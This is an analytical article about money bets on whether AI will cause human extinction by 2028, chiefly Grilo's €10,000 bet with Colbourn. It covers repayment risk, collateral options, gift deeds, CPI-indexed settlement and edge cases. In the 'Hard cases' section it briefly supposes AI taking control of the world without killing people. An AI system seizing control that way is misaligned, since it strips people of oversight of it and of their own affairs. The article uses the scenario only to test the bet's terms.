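Yudkowsky had raised a different objection with Colbourn in an earlier exchange on X, and a commenter restated it after the announcement. To be sure of repaying, Colbourn has to keep at least 20,000 euros in reserve, which he will never be able to use if he is right about extinction. He could instead give 10,000 euros of that money to PauseAI himself. PauseAI would receive the same amount, and he would have 10,000 euros left to spend and no debt.

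Colbourn answered that he expected to see the reserve again if humanity survived. Because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years, he planned to hold about half of his money for the long term, and the bet let him borrow against that half. This reasoning holds only for money he would have kept anyway, because only then does the bet take nothing from PauseAI today. Keeping that much in reserve also fits poorly with his claim that early donations are worth more than twice as much as later ones, which is an argument for donating more of it now.

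Simon Lermen described the general problem in 2026. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has little reason to expect repayment, but if he saves it and adds enough to cover the doubled repayment, he ties up twice the original sum until the extinction he expects. One reader suggested letting the pessimist pay a year after the test date, so that he could spend everything beforehand and then earn the money back. Colbourn's terms give him only January 2028 to pay, and he has no stable income.

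Lermen proposed betting instead on whether protective policies will pass, such as a national moratorium on data centres in the United States or an agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China. The pessimist would bet that the policy will pass, so he would win money if he expects to live long enough to use it and lose money if he expects to die soon anyway. He can therefore accept odds that others would refuse. His opponent needs a view only on whether the policy will pass.

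Readers also found problems with Lermen's proposed bet on a moratorium. Money for preventing extinction may be worth most when policies narrowly fail, and much less once excellent ones pass or when nothing is close to passing, so it is hard to know which side a pessimist should take. The bet would also give whoever took the other side a financial reason to help block a moratorium. The timing would be wrong for Colbourn too, because he wanted money for campaigning in 2024. The bet would tie up his stake during the campaign and pay out only after it had succeeded.

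### Grilo's estimate of the effect on animals

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. He took 90% of the repayment, subtracted the 10,000 euros he had paid and converted the result at $1.09 to the euro:

(0.9 × 20,000 − 10,000) × 1.09 = $8,720

This leaves out the growth the 10,000 euros would have earned in his stock fund, although he had counted that growth a few paragraphs earlier when deciding whether the bet was worth making. Without the bet, he would have had about 12,000 euros to donate by January 2028. Subtracting that amount instead gives about $6,600, roughly a quarter less.

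The error carries over into the benefits he calculated. He assumed that each extra dollar would pay for campaigns that improve 8.2 years of chicken life, for a total of 71,500 chicken-years, but the corrected total is about 54,000. He also converted the donations into healthy years of human life and then into 2,570 human lives saved, which the correction reduces to about 1,900. This conversion depends on how he weighs a chicken's suffering against a person's, and readers who give chickens less weight will get a far smaller number.

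A commenter called Joan asked whether Grilo had allowed for the fact that The Humane League also spends money on building the animal movement. He had not, and had assumed its other work was as cost-effective as its campaigns. His later doubts about whether chicken reforms help animals overall are a more serious problem, because the reforms might do more harm than good. He can still direct the money elsewhere in December 2027, so the $6,600 is a better measure of what he stands to gain than the number of chickens.

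## How repayment is secured and how the bet will be settled

All of these gains depend on Colbourn paying. Every lender faces counterparty risk, the risk that the borrower does not pay. It is unusually high in an end-of-the-world bet because the borrower doubts that the due date will ever come.

### Why a pessimist might not pay

In the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Stein-Perlman argued that a bet on doom cannot benefit the pessimist unless he plans to spend all his money before the debt is due. Colbourn replied that this would suit only "an immoral sociopath" who did not care what others thought of him.

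Sasha disagreed, arguing that a bad reputation matters little to someone who expects the world to end within four years, because it would last a couple of years at most. An altruist has an even stronger reason to spend everything. If the money might help prevent extinction, it seems crazy to hold it back for a creditor, and the altruist can deal with the damage to their reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survives. Sasha was considering such bets and gave this as one of the main reasons to be wary of them.

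Colbourn answered that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that he would object to such conduct even at 90%. He argued that the danger from AI exists because people are "burning the commons for short term gain", and that a pessimist who spent his creditor's money would be doing the same. This is consistent with his asking AI companies to give up profits for everyone's safety. But his answer is only a claim about his own character, and it doesn't remove the incentives Sasha pointed out.

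Grilo had also wondered whether Colbourn might keep the money to reduce the risk from AI further. He expected the world to look about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. That reasoning holds only if Grilo's forecast about AI is right. If AI is far more capable by January 2028 but has not yet caused human extinction, Colbourn could believe that campaign money is more valuable than ever and yet have to send more than 20,000 euros to an animal charity. A reader called Sam raised the same problem in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post. Sam thought Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to the idea that AI threatens humanity, and expected Caplan to reassess it as the risks became clearer.

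Grilo did not need to be sure of payment, because 60% of the money would be enough to match his stock fund. Colbourn's altruistic motive for the bet also reassured him. Colbourn said that in the worst case he could sell a rental house to pay.

### The safeguards they discussed

Colbourn preferred to offer his public reputation as security. He said he valued it more than the sums at stake, but accepted that strangers could not be expected to take his word for it. The bet is well known on the EA Forum, so a default would be hard to hide there. His break with effective altruism in 2026 may have made him care less about that audience's opinion. But he still campaigns in public and makes bets of this kind, and few people would take another one if he defaulted on this one.

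Grilo at first hoped to use the rental house as collateral, which he could claim if Colbourn didn't pay. Jason, the commenter who had questioned Grilo's first offer, told both men to get legal advice where Colbourn lived and warned that a court might refuse to enforce the contract because it was a gambling debt. To avoid this, he suggested treating the bet as an ordinary promissory note (a written promise to pay) backed by a mortgage. The note would not need to mention extinction, because extinction would cancel an ordinary debt anyway.

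A mortgage would have its own problems. Jason put the interest rate implied by Colbourn's five-year offer at about 14.4% and warned that a court might consider it usurious, or illegally high. The final terms make this problem worse because they imply about 21% on top of inflation. Mortgage lending is also heavily regulated, with formalities to ensure that borrowers understand the deal and other lenders know who has first claim on the property. In many places, a lender without first claim cannot easily force the sale of somebody's main home and may have to wait until the owner sells. This mattered less here because Colbourn lived elsewhere.

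Jason also suggested, as an "off-the-wall thought", that Colbourn could give the secured note to an unrelated charity, which might avoid some of the difficulties, but the two men did not adopt the idea. When another commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 if a building or similar asset secured the debt, Colbourn asked for a watertight way to do it. Someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that such a contract would not be enforceable. This advice is second-hand, and a properly drafted mortgage might be enforceable, but the legal work could cost much of what Grilo hoped to gain.

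Colbourn had also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until it is due. Both sides have to trust that third party, and the money is tied up for years. Colbourn preferred to keep his wealth in cryptocurrency, which complicates the arrangement further.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that releases funds automatically, so the parties trust its code instead of a person. Its weakness is that the cryptocurrency it holds can lose value. If Colbourn wanted the contract to cover a debt of 20,000 euros even after a 75% fall in cryptocurrency prices, he would have to lock up 80,000 euros' worth. He objected that he would lose investment opportunities. The lock-up argument also applies to both escrow and smart contracts, because the pessimist has to set aside more money than he receives.

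Paying through donations was the easiest solution, and Colbourn thought it made trust less of an issue. It reduces Grilo's loss if Colbourn doesn't repay, since the money will still have funded PauseAI rather than Colbourn's own spending, but it doesn't make Colbourn any more likely to repay. Grilo wrote that paying PauseAI felt "basically like making a big donation", which he was used to, and that it helped him justify the agreement to his family. Still, he had come to doubt the value of spending on existential risk, so he valued a donation to PauseAI much less than one to an animal charity.

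Colbourn and Grilo relied on their informal signatures and the public record of their agreement, and used none of the stronger safeguards. Colbourn said at the time that bets of this size between strangers might be "truly unprecedented", and that he was still looking for a workable way to guarantee payment.

### The agreements Colbourn made afterwards

Colbourn's next agreement, with bruce, was more formal. On 13 March 2025, bruce published a template by Tyrone-Jay Barugh for a conditional gift deed. In some legal systems, a deed can make a promise to give money binding. Colbourn owes each instalment of the $7,500 he promised bruce only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. bruce can take the money or name a charity to receive it.

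bruce hoped that a template would help others make similar arrangements, since doubts about enforceability seemed to be holding people back. But bruce chose this form because it was easy to use, and warned that it might not hold up in court. Another forum member, NickLaing, offered to make the same deal for half the amount and was willing to raise the threshold to five billion people, on the view that a disaster that left five billion would probably go on to leave one billion.

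Splitting the repayment also lets the creditor see early whether Colbourn pays. The first instalment, due in July 2026, was $3,125 in 2025 dollars, or about $3,260 at June 2026 prices. If Colbourn paid it, bruce and Grilo have good reason to expect the second. There is no public evidence that he paid or defaulted.

Caplan announced his $250 bet with Colbourn on 21 April 2026. Colbourn accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, and the bet is small enough that neither man has much reason to worry about security.

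| | Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $100 to Yudkowsky | €10,000 to PauseAI | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $250 to Colbourn |
| Repayment before inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | $500 |
| Deadline | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027, payment in January 2028 | July 2026 and January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |
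| Survival condition | Any biological humans on the Earth's surface | Colbourn or any heir alive | More than a billion biological humans alive | Same as in 2017 |
| Safeguard | Published terms, with a third party for disputes | Published terms and typed names | Gift deed | Published terms |

The published terms give the creditor no collateral. Ted Sanders, commenting on the 2017 bet, thought its value depended above all on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. The Grilo bet is large enough that neither side is likely to forget it.

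### Settling the bet

If Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027, the two sides have four things to do:

1. In December 2027, Grilo decides whether the money should go to him or to an organisation.
2. In January 2028, they look up the CPI for December 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for December 2025 came out on 13 January, so a similar schedule would leave a little over two weeks before the deadline.
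3. They divide that figure by the CPI for April 2024 and multiply the result by €20,000.
4. Colbourn transfers the money by 31 January.

The CPI for April 2024 was 313.548, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The latest figure is 337.511, for October 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) of 10 November. If this were the final figure, Colbourn would owe:

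€20,000 × (337.511 ÷ 313.548) = €20,000 × 1.0764 ≈ €21,529

American prices rose by about 3% a year between those two months. If they keep rising at that rate until December 2027, the debt will be about €22,300. Colbourn will also owe bruce the second instalment in January 2028, which would be about $4,800.

#### Gaps in the formula

The agreement refers to the CPI for all urban consumers and all items "as reported by the Federal Reserve Economic Data (FRED)", but two series fit that description. FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) is not seasonally adjusted. FRED also has a series under the same title that smooths out price changes that recur at the same time each year, and Equibles' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* reproduces it. The choice would have made a small difference in December 2025:

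| Series | April 2024 | December 2025 | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seasonally adjusted | 313.548 | 324.054 | €20,670 |
| Seasonally adjusted | 313.02 | 326.03 | €20,831 |

The seasonally adjusted series would have cost Colbourn about €160 more. The unadjusted series is the better choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* calls seasonally adjusted data "inappropriate" for contracts that track inflation, because the bureau can revise them for up to five years. The bureau updates its seasonal factors every February, so the adjusted figures for April 2024 and December 2027 could both change a few weeks after Colbourn had paid.

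The same advice includes naming the exact series, planning for revisions and considering a minimum payment. Grilo and Colbourn did none of these, but they did specify the base sum, the two months and the formula.

They also have no substitute if the December 2027 figure is missing. This is a real possibility, since the bureau never published an index for October 2025 because a lapse in government funding had stopped it from collecting prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Approximating missing data points* (2025) offers a remedy if all parties agree. They multiply the figures for the months before and after the gap and take the square root. For October 2025, this gives:

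√(324.800 × 324.122) ≈ 324.461

But for December 2027, Grilo and Colbourn would need the January 2028 figure, which would normally come out in February, after the payment deadline. They would have to agree to wait, or Colbourn could pay based on the November figure and correct the amount later.

Linking a euro debt to American prices could matter more than the choice of series. If prices rose by 12% in the United States but only 8% in the euro area, Colbourn's payment would buy about 4% more in the euro area than €20,000 would have bought in April 2024, a difference of roughly €800. If the two rates were reversed, he would gain by a similar amount. The terms are clear about this link, so the parties have no grounds to dispute it.

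### Hard cases

The condition is simple to apply if life goes on normally, but it gives stranger results if AI causes a disaster short of extinction.

If AI kills most people but an heir survives, the heir owes Grilo the full amount, even with only a few thousand people left. Under the deed with bruce, Colbourn would owe nothing once the population had fallen to a billion or below. Grilo would probably not collect in either case, because he would need a functioning bank and a government that still measured prices.

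If AI took control and killed nobody, Colbourn would owe the money under all three of his agreements, although he could fairly say that much of his warning had come true. Whether he could pay would depend on what the AI let people do with their property.

If something other than AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to pay. The terms of Caplan's 2017 bet count only an end of the world caused by AI, so he would technically win if an asteroid killed everyone. He said he would have accepted the same odds for an end from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings anyway.

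If AI caused human extinction in January 2028, Colbourn would have lost the bet, because he was still alive at the end of 2027, but he might never have to pay. He would have been right about the danger and wrong about the timing by only a few weeks.

**If people survive only as digital copies**, it is unclear whether a computer copy of Colbourn would owe the money, because he and Grilo wrote "alive" without defining it. Yudkowsky's terms and bruce's deed count only biological humans. Yudkowsky also ruled out arguments that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone into thinking they survived. Under his terms, the world has not ended if people still seem to be walking around and nobody definitely knows of any AGI-like event.

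**If Colbourn dies before the debt is due,** his heirs take it on under the agreement, but they did not sign it, and it does not divide the debt among them or limit it to what they inherit. They might also have spent their inheritance before January 2028 without knowing about the bet. Grilo would then depend on their goodwill, or on persuading a court that an informal promise binds an estate.

**If Grilo dies early,** Colbourn still owes the money, but to the organisation that Grilo last named, The Humane League. Caplan's winnings would instead go to his heirs. The Humane League has no contract of its own with Colbourn, and it would have to know about the bet to ask for payment. If Colbourn died too, his heirs would owe more than 20,000 euros to a charity that neither he nor they had chosen.
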